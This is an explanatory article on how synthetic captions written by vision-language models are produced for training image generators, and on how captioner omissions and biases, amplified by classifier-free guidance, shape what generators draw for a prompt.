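# How Model-Written Training Captions Shape What Image Generators Understand

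## From web alt-text to model-written captions

A text-to-image generator, such as Stable Diffusion, DALL-E or Midjourney, is a machine-learning model that produces an image from a written description, called a prompt. Developers train generators on hundreds of millions of images, sometimes billions, each paired with a text caption. What a generator draws for a word depends on the training images whose captions include that word. If most of the images with "bathtub" in their captions show white freestanding tubs, a user who types "bathtub" will mostly get tubs like those.

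Until about 2022, nearly all training captions for image generators came from web pages, where people had written them for their own purposes. Since late 2023, most developers who describe their training data have used captions that another model wrote.

### How a generator uses a caption

Most current generators are diffusion models. During training, software adds random noise to an image and feeds the noisy copy to a neural network along with the caption. The network estimates the added noise, and the training procedure adjusts its weights to reduce the error. A very noisy image could have come from many different pictures, and a caption such as "a white bathtub on a wooden floor" narrows the possibilities, so the network can make a better estimate. Training therefore pushes the network to use the words that carry information about the picture and ignore the rest. To make a new image, the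 generator starts from pure noise and removes it over a series of steps, using the user's prompt in place of the caption.

Some generators predict an image piece by piece, much as a language model predicts a sentence word by word. *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) introduced one of these, Google's Parti, which also learns from pairs of images and captions.

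Before a caption reaches the generator, a text encoder splits it into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns them into vectors, lists of numbers that reflect what each token means in context. The encoder is usually a language model that has already been trained. *i1* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) traces a move from the text half of CLIP, a model described below, to Google's language model T5 and then to large language models. The choice of encoder limits what a caption can teach. CLIP's encoder accepts at most 77 tokens, so *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words* (Segalis, Valevski and colleagues, 2023) kept its training captions to one or two sentences. In *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, the research paper on OpenAI's DALL-E 3, Betker, Goh and colleagues suspect that T5 causes the system's spelling mistakes, because T5's tokens stand for whole words and the generator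 has to work out the letters.

Most of these systems also use classifier-free guidance, a sampling method from Ho and Salimans's *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) that strengthens the influence of the prompt on the image. Developers blank out the caption for a small share of training examples, 10% in the experiments of Brack, Katakol and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train your Text-to-Image Model*, so that a single network learns to predict both with text and without it. When it generates, the system computes both predictions and exaggerates the difference between them:

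guided prediction = G(z) + λ × (G(z, c) − G(z))

Here z is the noise, c is the prompt and λ is the guidance strength. At λ = 0 the prompt has no effect, and above 1 the result moves away from the prediction made without text, as *Generative Models* (2026) explains. Zeng and colleagues set the strength to 12. Guidance at that level amplifies whatever difference the prompt makes, including any part that comes from a bad caption.

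A captioner takes an image and writes a text description of it. Most captioners are now vision-language models (VLMs), which are language models that accept images as well as text. The developer supplies an image and an instruction, and the VLM writes its answer one token at a time. For i1, an open generator from Princeton, Zeng and colleagues gave the VLM Qwen3-VL each training image with the instruction "Describe the image in detail using one paragraph." Recaptioning means replacing or supplementing a dataset's captions with captions written by a captioner, which are called synthetic captions. A dense caption is a long synthetic caption that covers subject, background, colours, layout and style.

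Researchers often measure how well an image and a text match with the CLIP score. CLIP consists of two encoders, one for images and one for text, which OpenAI trained together on 400 million image and caption pairs from the web. Training brought the two vectors (embeddings) of a matching pair close together and pushed mismatched ones apart. Hessel and colleagues proposed in *CLIPScore* (2021) that this closeness could serve to grade captions without any human-written caption for comparison. Betker and colleagues use it to grade generated images, in this form:

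CLIP score = 100 × (z_image · z_text) / (‖z_image‖ ‖z_text‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, so vectors that point the same way score 100 and vectors at right angles score 0. Real pairs score within a narrow range. Averages in the DALL-E 3 paper run from about 26 to 34, and a one-point gap between two generators is sizeable there. The original metric multiplies the cosine by 2.5 (*Evaluation of Multilingual Image Captioning*, 2025), so scores from different papers may be on different scales.

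Researchers disagree about how far to trust the CLIP score. Betker and colleagues chose it because it correlates strongly with text-image similarity, while Brack and colleagues avoided it because it tracks human preference poorly. Both can be right, since people also prefer images for their looks. But CLIP was trained to match images with web captions, which recaptioning is supposed to improve on.

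### What alt-text leaves out

Most web captions are alt-text, the text that a page's HTML attaches to an image. Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION, a public dataset that uses alt-text as its captions. Under web accessibility guidelines, alt-text should convey an image's meaning and intent. Segalis and colleagues point out that this need not involve describing the image literally.

Betker and colleagues show a photograph of a white bathtub whose original alt-text was "now at victorian plumbing.co.uk". A generator can learn very little about bathtubs from that text. Their captioner's short version mentions a modern white tub on a wooden floor. The dense version, five sentences long, adds the wooden wall behind the tub, three pendant lamps, a large window and a potted plant. It also describes the bathroom as "luxurious", with a "serene and relaxing ambiance", which nobody could check against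 the photograph.

Alt-text commonly omits secondary objects, such as the sink in a kitchen or the stop sign beside a road. It also tends to leave out the number, position, colour and size of objects, and any writing visible in the picture. Alt-text for a portrait may name the sitter and the photographer without describing the clothes, pose or background. Some alt-text is unrelated to the image because the page's author used it for an advertisement or a joke.

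Segalis and colleagues asked people to rate captions for 100 random images on a scale of 1 to 5, considering both faithfulness and completeness. Alt-text averaged 2.9 and the long synthetic captions averaged 4.3. The sample is small, and the single rating does not separate gains in faithfulness from gains in completeness.

Model-written captions can describe each image more fully but use a smaller vocabulary across the dataset. In *PIXART-α*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2023) used LLaVA, an early open VLM, to recaption LAION images. The average number of nouns per image rose from 6.4 to 20.9, but the number of different nouns that appeared more than ten times across the collection fell from 210,000 to 85,000.

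Some of that lost vocabulary was surely clutter, since shop listings are full of product codes, but some of it was knowledge. In one of their examples, the alt-text gives the make, model and year of a Kawasaki jet ski and the town in Virginia where it was. LLaVA's caption describes a smiling man on a green and white jet ski near a beach. The caption is far better for teaching a generator what a jet ski ride looks like, but it can't teach the generator what a Kawasaki looks like because it leaves out the name.

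### From Parti to general practice

Synthetic captions had a small role in training image generators before DALL-E 3. For one of the training datasets for Parti (June 2022), whose images had only category labels, Yu and colleagues switched at random between the labels and captions from SimVLM, a Google model. In September 2022, the volunteers behind LAION released *LAION COCO* (Schuhmann, Köpf and colleagues, 2022), a set of 600 million captions for web images, generated with a small captioner called BLIP. The captions averaged about nine words, by the count in *BLIP3-KALE* (2024). Human evaluators who saw 400 of them, with no human captions mixed in, judged 47.5% to be human-written. The team also published some failures, including a caption that described an older man with his hand on his chest as having a heart attack.

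People training VLMs were also replacing alt-text with synthetic captions in their own data. *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024) describes work from 2023 in which replacing poor alt-text this way helped, but the synthetic captions' limited variety capped the improvement at large scale. The missing nouns in LLaVA's captions are consistent with that explanation.

October 2023 was the turning point for image generators. PixArt-α, from Huawei's research lab and several universities, learned to connect text and images from dense captions written by LLaVA. OpenAI had unveiled DALL-E 3 in September. It released the model to paying ChatGPT users on October 19, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI integrates its latest image generator DALL-E 3 into ChatGPT app* (2023). VentureBeat reported that the research paper by Betker and colleagues came out the same day. OpenAI had trained DALL-E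 3 on 95% synthetic captions and 5% original ones. Also in October, Segalis and colleagues at Google published RECAP, a method they used to further train Stable Diffusion on 10 million recaptioned images. They described DALL-E 3 as concurrent work with very similar main ideas.

OpenAI's two accounts of DALL-E 3 differ on how much the captions improved it. The product page, *DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT*, credits the new captioner with the system's reliable text, hands and faces, as well as its ability to follow long prompts. In a footnote to the research paper, Betker and colleagues warn against using a comparison with DALL-E 2 to measure the effect of synthetic captions, because DALL-E 3 had many other improvements. Their smaller experiments and RECAP provide better evidence because only the captions changed.

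Other developers also adopted synthetic captions. Stability AI used them for Stable Diffusion 3, and Playground v3 was trained only on them. In June 2025, Brack and colleagues called the practice the de facto standard but wrote that the literature offered almost no evidence on how to do it well. A year later, Zeng and colleagues wrote that most text-to-image models since Parti and DALL-E 3 had used synthetic captions. The practice spread partly because it improved prompt following and partly because it let developers train on good image collections that came with no text.

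Captions have since become one of the main areas in which developers compete. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, argues that better captioning contributed more over the previous two years than any new network design. That judgement is based on reports from developers, who usually change many things at once, so the effect of captioning is hard to isolate. *VIVECaption* (Ananth, Liu and Cai, 2026), from Adobe, calls caption quality a critical bottleneck because VLMs still describe things that are not in the image.

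Alt-text is still used in training. The open generator Qwen-Image trains on a mixture that includes it, according to Wu and colleagues, and *Nucleus-Image* (2026) gives existing web text to the captioner as context, without assuming that it is true. No one outside the companies knows exactly how far the shift has gone, because many developers publish a model's weights but not its training data. Those who do describe their data now report captioning on a very large scale. *Lens* (2026) used a single one-paragraph instruction to caption a training set of 800 million images. The instruction asked for the main objects, their attributes and relations, and the background, in fewer than 500 words.

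Millions of people write web captions, and they make different mistakes. One page might label a bathtub as a special offer and another by its catalogue number, but over enough images much of this averages out. A captioning model, however, repeats its mistakes across the whole dataset. If it tends to leave out something visible (an omission) or add something the image does not show (a hallucination), the generator is trained on the same error repeatedly, and nothing in its training distinguishes that error from ordinary usage. For example, Betker and colleagues reported in 2023 that their captioner was unreliable about where objects were in relation to each other, and that DALL-E 3, which was trained on its captions, was too.

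## How a training set is recaptioned

To recaption a dataset, people choose a captioning model, write its instruction and decide how long the captions should be. They may check a hundred or a thousand captions before running the model on every image. Nobody can read all the captions for 100 million images, so these few early choices determine most of the wording.

### The captioner behind DALL-E 3

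Many captioners of 2023 wrote only a few words about the main subject. OpenAI wanted much more detail, so it trained its own. Betker and colleagues started from an ordinary language model, which learns to predict each token of a text from the tokens before it. Training adjusts the model's weights, Θ, to make this sum as large as possible:

L(t) = Σⱼ log P(tⱼ | tⱼ₋ₖ, …, tⱼ₋₁; Θ)

Here t is the caption, tⱼ is its j-th token, and k is the number of earlier tokens that the model takes into account. P is the probability that the model gives to the token that really comes next. A model trained this way can write plausible captions, but they have nothing to do with any particular image. To make it a captioner, the researchers added the image as a further condition:

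L(t, i) = Σⱼ log P(tⱼ | tⱼ₋ₖ, …, tⱼ₋₁; zⱼ; F(i); Θ)

F(i) is the CLIP embedding of image i. The paper does not define zⱼ. A plain language model cannot reliably predict from the words "a white" whether "horse", "van" or "bathtub" comes next. If it is also given the embedding of a bathroom photograph, it can put most of the probability on "bathtub", and training pushes it to do so.

The captioner uses an image's embedding instead of its pixels because there are too many pixels to process efficiently. A colour image 256 pixels square contains 196,608 numbers, and one public version of CLIP reduces these to 512, which loses a lot of information. Since CLIP learned from web captions, its embeddings may contain little information about layout. This could be one reason the captioner has trouble with the placement of objects, though Betker and colleagues do not make the connection.

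OpenAI first trained the captioner on its own pairs of images and text. Following a Google model called CoCa, it trained the captioner to match images with captions, as CLIP does, and to write captions at the same time. The resulting captioner was good but tended to leave out details, much like the text it had learned from.

To change that, they built a small dataset of captions that described only the main subject of each image, and trained the base captioner further on it to write what they call short synthetic captions. Starting again from the base captioner, they trained a second version to write dense captions, using a small dataset of long captions that also covered the surroundings, background, visible text, style and colours. They ran both versions on every image in the training set.

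The paper doesn't give the size of the two small datasets or identify who wrote them. The writers had a great deal of influence, because if their long examples mentioned mood or lighting, the captioner would learn to mention them across the whole collection. Its phrase about a bathroom's "serene and relaxing ambiance" may come from those examples or from its earlier training text, and only OpenAI could find out which.

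Segalis and colleagues describe the same step in more detail for RECAP. They asked human raters to write two captions for each of 100 images, one in a single short sentence and one in "1-2 detailed sentences". They accepted the captions without further refinement, then used them to train PaLI, a Google captioner, for 300 steps. The short and long examples began with different fixed prefixes, so the model could later write either kind on request. It then captioned 10 million photographs, or 100,000 for each image that people had described.

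The extra training seems to have passed on the raters' phrasing too. One rater wrote of a blue car that "it is placed near the car shed". Before the training, PaLI described one picture as "a motorcycle with a black background". Afterwards, its long caption for the same picture ended with "it is placed on a black background". Two published examples can't establish a pattern, but "it is placed" is an odd way to describe a motorcycle, and the small set of human captions is the obvious source.

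### Picking an existing model

Developers can now skip most of this work. Open VLMs write long descriptions without special training, so a team can download one and give it an instruction instead of building a small dataset of example captions. The standard for a good description then depends on the company that trained the VLM, which may not have had image generators in mind.

The choice of VLM also affects the vocabulary of the captions. In *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models*, Tao, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave four VLMs the same 10,000 images and the same three instructions, then trained a classifier to identify which model had written each caption. It was right 99.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Typical phrases included "lighting suggests" for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, "slightly low angle" for Gemini 1.5 Pro and "central focus" for Qwen3-VL. In a test with three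 of the models, accuracy stayed above 95% even after another language model had paraphrased the captions, so the captioners must differ in what they mention as well as in how they word it.

Three projects from 2026 chose their captioning models in different ways. For *GPIC*, a public dataset of 100 million training images from Stanford and other institutions, Chandrasegaran, Sargent and colleagues (2026) compared four sizes of Qwen3-VL on 1,520 images. Human annotators had corrected a model-written caption for each image, and a language model scored the candidates against the corrected versions. On overall summary quality, the version with 4 billion parameters scored 1.68 out of 2 and the largest scored 1.73. They chose the smaller one because it was much faster, writing about 56 short captions a second on one H100 chip. It also had the best score for spatial understanding, but that was only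 1.60, so its captions could still misplace many objects. Since the reference captions began as model output, this test probably catches false statements better than it catches omissions.

Speed matters because the job is large. Captioning all of GPIC took about 1,500 GPU-hours. That would cost about $3,000 at $2 an hour, the rental price that *Z-Image* (2025), a technical report from Alibaba, assumes for a comparable chip.

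For *MONET*, an open dataset of 103.8 million images from the company Jasper, Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) compared about ten captioners on 100 images. They judged each captioner by its speed and by the complexity and quality of its captions, and checked the automatic quality scores against votes from people. They chose four because they expected any single one to bias the wording. Florence-2 writes short captions that resemble users' prompts, while InternVL3, ShareGPT4V and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite write long ones. Building the dataset took about 175,000 GPU-hours, and recaptioning accounted for 79% of that. This is roughly 90 times what GPIC needed for a similar number of images, although the chips were different.

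For i1, Zeng and colleagues used the most direct test. They captioned one dataset, ImageNet-22K, with five VLMs, trained a separate generator on each set of captions, and compared the generators. The choice of VLM made a substantial difference, and they picked Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, the large model that the GPIC team had passed over for speed. Training five generators takes much more compute than scoring a thousand captions, but it measures how the captions affect the generator, which is what the developer cares about.

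### Writing the instruction

Developers who use an existing VLM can influence its captions mainly through the instruction. Zeng and colleagues used eight words to request one detailed paragraph and specified nothing else. Their experiments drew on 168 million images. For the final generator, they dropped one dataset and stored up to five captions per image, or about 450 million captions in total, based on the dataset sizes they report. Projects also reuse short instructions like this one. The instruction in *Efficient Scaling of Diffusion Transformers for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), "Describe this image and its style in a very detailed manner", came from earlier work.

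Zeng and colleagues made an exception for two datasets of images that contain a lot of text. Those datasets came with correct transcriptions, which the instruction included so the captioner did not have to read the text. For images of handwriting, they also told the captioner to report the text's font, size, colour, location and rotation.

By contrast, Chandrasegaran and colleagues wrote four instructions, each about a page long or more. One produces a list of three to eight tags, and the other three produce short, medium and long captions, ranging from a sentence of 12 to 25 words to a description of five to seven sentences. The language has to be simple enough for a middle-school student. For the long captions, they instruct the captioner to imagine describing the scene over the phone, and to cover objects first, then their attributes, then poses and actions, then layout. All four instructions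 prohibit guessing.

Such rules determine what a generator can learn. In GPIC, only the long captions, which make up 9% of the dataset, have to include any legible text in the picture. Short and medium captions are supposed to omit text unless it is large, readable and necessary to identify the scene, and the tags leave it out altogether.

But a VLM does not follow every rule. One of the team's published short captions transcribes the label on a small glass of beer, which nobody needs to recognise the scene. A long caption of a house with a pink canopy on the lawn ends by "suggesting an outdoor gathering or event", despite the ban on guessing. A detailed instruction narrows the range of captions, but developers still have to read some of the output to know what the captions contain.

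Other teams break the task into steps or supply more information. The captioner in *Z-Image* first transcribes all the text in an image, then writes a caption that includes it. According to the report, this order leaves out fewer words, especially when the text is long or dense. The captioner keeps the text in its original language, because a generator trained on translated captions might draw the translation. It also receives metadata about the image, which helps it name people, landmarks and events correctly. In one example, it identifies West Lake in Hangzhou, which it might have called "a lake" from the pixels alone. The team wanted plain, factual captions and excluded subjective interpretation, which they considered useless for image generation.

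Wan-Image, another generator from 2026, uses captions based on a list of topics that people chose in advance for each kind of image. According to Wu and colleagues, it sorts images into five categories and draws on a pool of 25 attributes. The caption for a photorealistic image covers 14 of them, and the caption for a chart covers 10.

### Preparing the image

Software usually shrinks images before captioning, since larger images take longer to process. For i1, the software cropped each image to a central square and shrank the square to 512 by 512 pixels if it was larger. Because the generator trains on the same square, cropping first keeps the caption from describing anything outside it. The GPIC team used uncropped images in their captioner comparison.

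Shrinking an image can remove details that its caption should include. A photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels might show a shop sign with letters 60 pixels high. After the crop and the reduction to 512 pixels, the letters are about 10 pixels high, and the captioner may misread them or leave them out. *Playground v3* (Liu, Akhgari and colleagues, 2024), a paper on the commercial generator of the same name, found that detailed captions depend heavily on whether the vision encoder, the part of a VLM that processes the image, can handle high resolution.

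Some loss of resolution does no harm if the captioner's images are still sharper than the generator's. This was the case in i1's first and longest stage of training, which used images of only 256 by 256 pixels. The reverse is worse, because a generator trained on large images with captions written from small ones will train on details that no caption mentions.

### Sampling and filtering

At each step, a captioner assigns a probability to every possible next token. The developer decides whether the software always takes the most likely token or draws one at random according to the probabilities. Suppose a captioner gives "sofa" 60% and "couch" 40% for every image of a sofa. If the software always takes the likelier word, every sofa in the dataset is labeled "sofa" and the generator gets no training on the word "couch". Random drawing keeps both words, but it also lets through more unlikely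 tokens, some of which are mistakes.

Another option is to write several captions for each image and choose among them. *On the Scalability of Diffusion-based Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) ranked five captions per image by the captioner's confidence. Generators did slightly better when trained on captions drawn at random from the five than when always trained on the top-ranked one.

Developers filter images much more thoroughly than captions. Aubin and colleagues began with 2.9 billion pairs of images and text. From the two largest sources, they removed small images and those with low automatic aesthetic scores, which left about 91 million. Adding smaller collections and synthetic images brought the total to 121.1 million. They then cut the set to 118.6 million with safety filters, to 111.5 million by removing near-duplicates, and to 103.8 million with filters for resolution, stock-photo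 websites and watermarks. The captioners started work on the real images only after this filtering, so none of these filters could catch a bad caption.

Captioning is also the last stage for GPIC. Qwen3-VL-4B first removed images it classified as unsafe or poor quality, about 0.65% of the source pool, and then captioned the rest. If the model handles some kind of image poorly, it may both discard good examples and describe the remaining ones badly.

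The Z-Image team checks both web captions and synthetic ones. A Chinese version of CLIP scores how well each web caption matches its image, and the team discards pairs with low scores. People and AI models review samples of the synthetic captions. Human experts correct the ones that fail, and the team retrains the captioner on the corrections, so each correction can improve the captions for many other images.

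### Storing one caption or several

A generator usually trains on the same image many times. If each image has only one caption, the generator also trains on the same sentence every time. The first stage of i1's training drew equally on 11 datasets and used about a billion images, counting repeats, so each image in the smallest dataset appeared about 75 times. With five captions per image, each caption appeared only about 15 times.

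Liu and colleagues stored six captions per image, ranging from fine detail to a broad concept, and picked one at random each time the image was used in training. They wanted the generator to learn that a general word and a detailed description can fit the same picture. They also report that this reduced overfitting on small datasets. Z-Image uses five kinds of caption: long, medium, short, tags, and simulated user prompts. The simulated prompts are mostly incomplete, to give the generator practice with requests from users who might describe a woman's dress but not the street behind her.

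The captioner doesn't have to process the image again for every version. In *OmniCaptioner* (2025), a text-only language model shortens the long caption to a medium one, then shortens that to a short one. It also extracts tags from a detailed caption. This takes little compute, but the language model doesn't have access to the image, so it can't restore anything the long caption left out and may repeat any errors.

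Some developers also keep the web text. Each time the DALL-E 3 training software loaded an image, it picked the synthetic caption or the original at random, with fixed odds. Stable Diffusion 3 used equal shares of original text and captions from CogVLM, an existing VLM. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the paper on that system, explains the mix: a generator trained on synthetic captions may forget concepts outside the captioner's knowledge.

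The table lists what developers have published about their captions. MONET and GPIC are datasets, RECAP is a method for training a generator, and the others are generators.

| Name and year | Captioner | Synthetic share of captions | Captions per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 (2023) | OpenAI's own, in two versions | 95% | short, long and original |
| RECAP (2023) | PaLI, adapted with 100 images | 100% | short and long |
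| Stable Diffusion 3 (2024) | CogVLM | 50% | original and synthetic |
| Playground v3 (2024) | Playground's own | 100% | six |
| Z-Image (2025) | Alibaba's own | synthetic captions for every image | five kinds |
| MONET (2026) | four existing VLMs | up to the user | several |
| GPIC (2026) | Qwen3-VL-4B | 100% | one, in one of four formats |
| i1 (2026) | Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | nearly 100% | one to five |

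The best-known commercial generators are mostly missing because, as Chandrasegaran and colleagues note, their developers seldom publish training details. Zeng and colleagues list Qwen-Image, HiDream-I1 and FLUX.1 among the models whose developers released the weights without a recipe for the training data. Z-Image is also on the list, although its report describes the captioner at length. Some details are available only from competitors. According to *Z-Image*, both Qwen-Image and ByteDance's Seedream 4.0 use separate modules to detect text and watermarks.

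Even a detailed report may omit what others need to reproduce the captions. Anyone can run Qwen3-VL with the published instructions for i1 or GPIC and see what kind of text those projects produced. For DALL-E 3, two small sets of example captions took the place of an instruction, and OpenAI has not released them.

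## How captions fix what a prompt means to the generator

Betker and colleagues warned that a captioner can have hard-to-detect tendencies that will become biases in a generator trained on its captions. This happens even if the training goes perfectly. Basic probability explains why and gives an idea of how large the effect can be.

### Bayes' rule applied to the training set

Let p(x) be the share of a developer's image collection made up of images like x. The captioner may write different captions for the same image, so let q(c|x) be the probability that it writes caption c for image x. The pair (x, c) then appears in the training set with frequency p(x)q(c|x).

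Since many different originals could lie behind the same noisy image, the noise estimate with the smallest average squared error is an average over all of them, weighted by how often each one appears in the training set with that caption. A network that makes this best estimate at every noise level will produce images in the same proportions as the training images that carry caption c:

p(x|c) = p(x) q(c|x) / Σₓ′ p(x′) q(c|x′)

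The sum runs over every image x′ in the collection and gives the caption's overall frequency. This is Bayes' rule applied to the training set. *Label-Noise Robust Diffusion Models* (Na, Kim and colleagues, 2024) gives the equivalent result for images with wrong labels. The network that best satisfies the usual training objective learns which images carry each label, whether or not the label is correct. Generators that predict an image piece by piece have the same optimum, since they also learn to match the training distribution.

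The formula contains no term for what a phrase means in English. Only the captioner's relative rates matter. If it wrote "bathtub" half as often for every image, the top and bottom of the fraction would both halve and the generator would draw the same tubs. For two kinds of image, A and B, the rule becomes:

p(A|c) / p(B|c) = [p(A) / p(B)] × [q(c|A) / q(c|B)]

The first factor on the right is how common A is compared with B in the collection. The second, the likelihood ratio, is how much more likely the captioner is to use the phrase for A than for B.

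### Three invented examples

These examples use made-up numbers to illustrate the arithmetic. Here, c is a phrase within a caption, not the whole caption.

Suppose a collection has 1,000 photographs of a rare bird, species A, and 9,000 of a common one, species B. The captioner writes "A" for 60% of the A photographs and 10% of the B photographs. That makes 600 correct captions and 900 wrong ones, so only 40% of the 1,500 images captioned "A" show species A. A generator that learned perfectly from these captions would draw species B 60% of the time when asked for species A.

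If the original alt-text named A on only 30% of the A photographs but on just 1% of the B photographs, it would identify half as many of the rare birds as the captioner. But 300 of the 390 images with "A" in their alt-text (77%) would show the right species. The alt-text would be 30 times as likely to name A on an A photograph as on a B photograph, while the captioner is only 6 times as likely. To match this likelihood ratio, the captioner would have to cut its false names from 10% of the B photographs to 2%. Mistakes like this are a problem for DALL-E 3, whose captioner invented names for plants and birds.

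Mixing in some alt-text does little for a name that the captioner also uses. With 95% synthetic captions, as in DALL-E 3, the share of "A" images that show species A would rise from 40% to 40.5%. With the equal mix used for Stable Diffusion 3, it would reach 48%. But for a name that the captioner never writes, such as "Kawasaki" in the jet ski example, the alt-text provides the whole meaning, however small its share, as long as the generator gets enough examples to learn from.

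A generator with the 40% problem would draw one of the two birds, not a cross between them. Na and colleagues show that its noise estimate is a weighted average of the estimates for each true class, with weights that change as the noise is removed. When the image is almost all noise, the weights are close to the overall mix of classes under that label. Near the end, almost all the weight is on the class the picture already resembles. The generator therefore settles on a species early and draws it well, but it may be the wrong species.

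This makes false labels hard to spot from image quality. Na and colleagues trained generators on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, after changing some of the labels at random. They measured quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares generated images as a group with real ones and ignores labels. FID, where lower is better, rose only slightly, from 1.92 with clean labels to 2.07 with 40% of them wrong. For a measure that does depend on the labels, they trained a classifier on the generated images and tested it on real ones. Its accuracy fell from 77.7% to 47.2%. Accuracy recovered to 62.3% when the researchers used the known rate of each mistake to correct the training objective, but developers seldom know their captioner's error rates this well.

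The second example concerns spatial relations. In a set of 1,000 photographs, half show a dog to the left of a cat and half show it to the right. The captioner gets the side right 60% of the time, so it writes "a dog to the left of a cat" for 300 photographs where this is true and 200 where it is false. Given that caption as a prompt, a generator that learned perfectly from this data would put the dog on the left 60% of the time. If the captioner were right only 50% of the time, the words "to the left of" would carry no information about position, and training would teach the generator to ignore them.

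Unbalanced collections make unusual arrangements even harder to get. If 90 of 100 table settings have the fork to the left of the plate, the same captioner will write "fork to the right of the plate" for 6 of the 10 settings where it is true and for 36 of the 90 where it is false. Only 6 of those 42 captions are correct, so a user who asks for a fork on the right would get one 14% of the time.

In the third example, a collection has 100 photographs of kitchens, 80 white and 20 in other colours, and every caption is true. Since white is unremarkable, the captioner mentions the colour of only 10% of the white kitchens but 90% of the others. That leaves 74 captions that don't mention colour, 72 of them for white kitchens. A user who types "a kitchen" will therefore get a white one 97% of the time. Checking captions for false statements would not reveal this skew. The share of white kitchens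 would match the collection's 80% if the captioner mentioned colour equally often for both kinds.

Generators trained on alt-text do pick up defaults this way. In *GRADE*, Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues (2024) searched LAION for captions that mention an object without stating or implying some feature of it, such as a cookie's shape. They used GPT-4o to record that feature in the training images and in images that three versions of Stable Diffusion generated from the same captions. The frequencies of the feature's values in the two sets of images had correlations of 0.73 to 0.88, depending on the version. With new prompts that also left the feature out, the correlations were 0.61 to 0.72. The lower correlations could come from differences in wording, since the new prompts put objects in settings that the training captions may not have covered.

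A generator can appear to amplify a bias when it is reproducing the training images whose captions match its prompt. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) found that women made up 25% of the people in LAION images captioned with the word "engineer", but only 10% of the engineers that Stable Diffusion drew. People writing captions are more likely to state gender when it is unexpected, and among the engineer captions that did not state it, women also made up 10% of the people pictured. Across 62 occupations, the apparent amplification averaged 12.6 percentage points. It fell to 4.4 when the researchers compared the generated images only with training images whose captions left out gender and resembled the prompts.

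### What guidance does to the proportions

Some of that leftover exaggeration may come from classifier-free guidance, which multiplies the difference between the generator's predictions with and without the prompt. Taking logarithms of Bayes' rule shows what this difference contains:

log p(x|c) − log p(x) = log q(c|x) − log p(c)

Here p(c) is the overall frequency of the caption, which is the same for every image. The prompt therefore pushes the picture towards images for which the captioner is more likely to write c. Multiplying the push by a guidance strength w (called λ in the earlier formula) has roughly the effect of raising the captioner's probability to the power w:

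guided share of x ∝ p(x) q(c|x)ʷ

*Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the distribution that guidance was introduced to sample from. At w = 1, it is the same as the formula without guidance.

The table applies it to the invented examples, including a second version of the bird example. In this version, each photograph of A still has a 60% chance of getting the right name, but the captioner always misnames the same 900 photographs of B, perhaps because they show the bird from behind.

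| Result for the prompt | w = 1 | w = 2 | w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A" gives species A, with mistakes scattered at random | 40% | 80% | 96% |
| "A" gives species A, with the same 900 images always misnamed | 40% | 29% | 19% |
| "Left of" puts the dog on the left | 60% | 69% | 77% |
| "A kitchen" gives a white kitchen | 97.3% | 99.7% | 99.97% |

Guidance favours the images the captioner is most likely to describe with the phrase. If the captioner's mistakes are random, these are mostly the correct images, and stronger guidance removes much of the error. If it makes the same mistake every time it captions a certain kind of picture, guidance can favour the mistakes. A captioner that always takes the most likely next token writes the same caption for a given image each time, so all its mistakes are consistent. Then q is either 0 or 1, so raising it to a power changes nothing, and the share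 of species A stays at 40% at any guidance strength.

Stronger guidance strengthens defaults, because the captioner is much more likely to leave out the colour of a white kitchen than that of a red one. Kim and colleagues prove that the target proportions of two groups of people stay the same at every guidance strength if the captioner's probability of writing the prompt has the same distribution in both groups. The theorem applies equally to kitchens. They also found that the proportions of groups in images from FLUX.2, a recent generator, drifted as they changed the guidance strength. The same thing happened with a version of Stable Diffusion that other researchers had trained to give balanced results at one particular strength. A measured default therefore holds only for the guidance setting used to measure it.

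Real samplers do not follow the power formula exactly. If they did, then at the strength of 12 that Zeng and colleagues use for i1, a captioner that was right about "left of" only 60% of the time would be good enough for a generator to get it right 99% of the time, and spatial relations would hardly be a problem. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, show that neither of two standard sampling methods produces the formula's distribution when combined with guidance, and *What does guidance do?* (2024) proves the mismatch in a simple setting. The mismatch arises because the sampler combines the two predictions separately at each noise level, and sharpening a noisy distribution gives a different result from sharpening the clean one and then adding noise.

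Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, analyse guidance in a model simple enough to solve exactly. In this model, images that fit the prompt form several clusters, while the prediction without a prompt treats all images as one broad cloud. Guidance exaggerates whatever distinguishes each cluster from the average image, in proportion to the guidance strength. It also pulls the results towards a single image, the one the sampler would produce if its starting noise were all zeros, though only up to a limit. The researchers found both effects in large image generators too. If captions have tied "a kitchen" to white rooms, guidance could make the kitchens look whiter and more alike, as well as making white ones more common.

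It is less clear how much this matters for everyday defaults. Rassin and colleagues generated images from their new prompts at the software's default settings, which for Stable Diffusion include guidance. On a diversity scale from 0 to 1, the three versions scored between 0.58 and 0.68, and the matching training images scored 0.64 or 0.65. Guidance did not noticeably reduce variety on average, although particular features could still have changed a lot.

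### Where real generators depart from the formula

Generators are useful because they learn from parts of captions and recombine them, rather than following the formula exactly. A dense caption of 100 words probably occurs only once in the training set, so a generator that fit the formula perfectly would just reproduce its one training image. For a prompt that the captioner would never write, the formula gives zero divided by zero. Because generators recombine parts, what they learn about "left of" from dogs and cats also affects how they place chairs and tables. Errors can therefore spread to objects that the captioner describes correctly, and the benefits of good captions can spread in the same way. The formula doesn't determine how a generator will respond to an unfamiliar kind of prompt. In experiments by Brack and colleagues, generators trained on dense captions responded to very short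 prompts with generic choices such as grey backgrounds.

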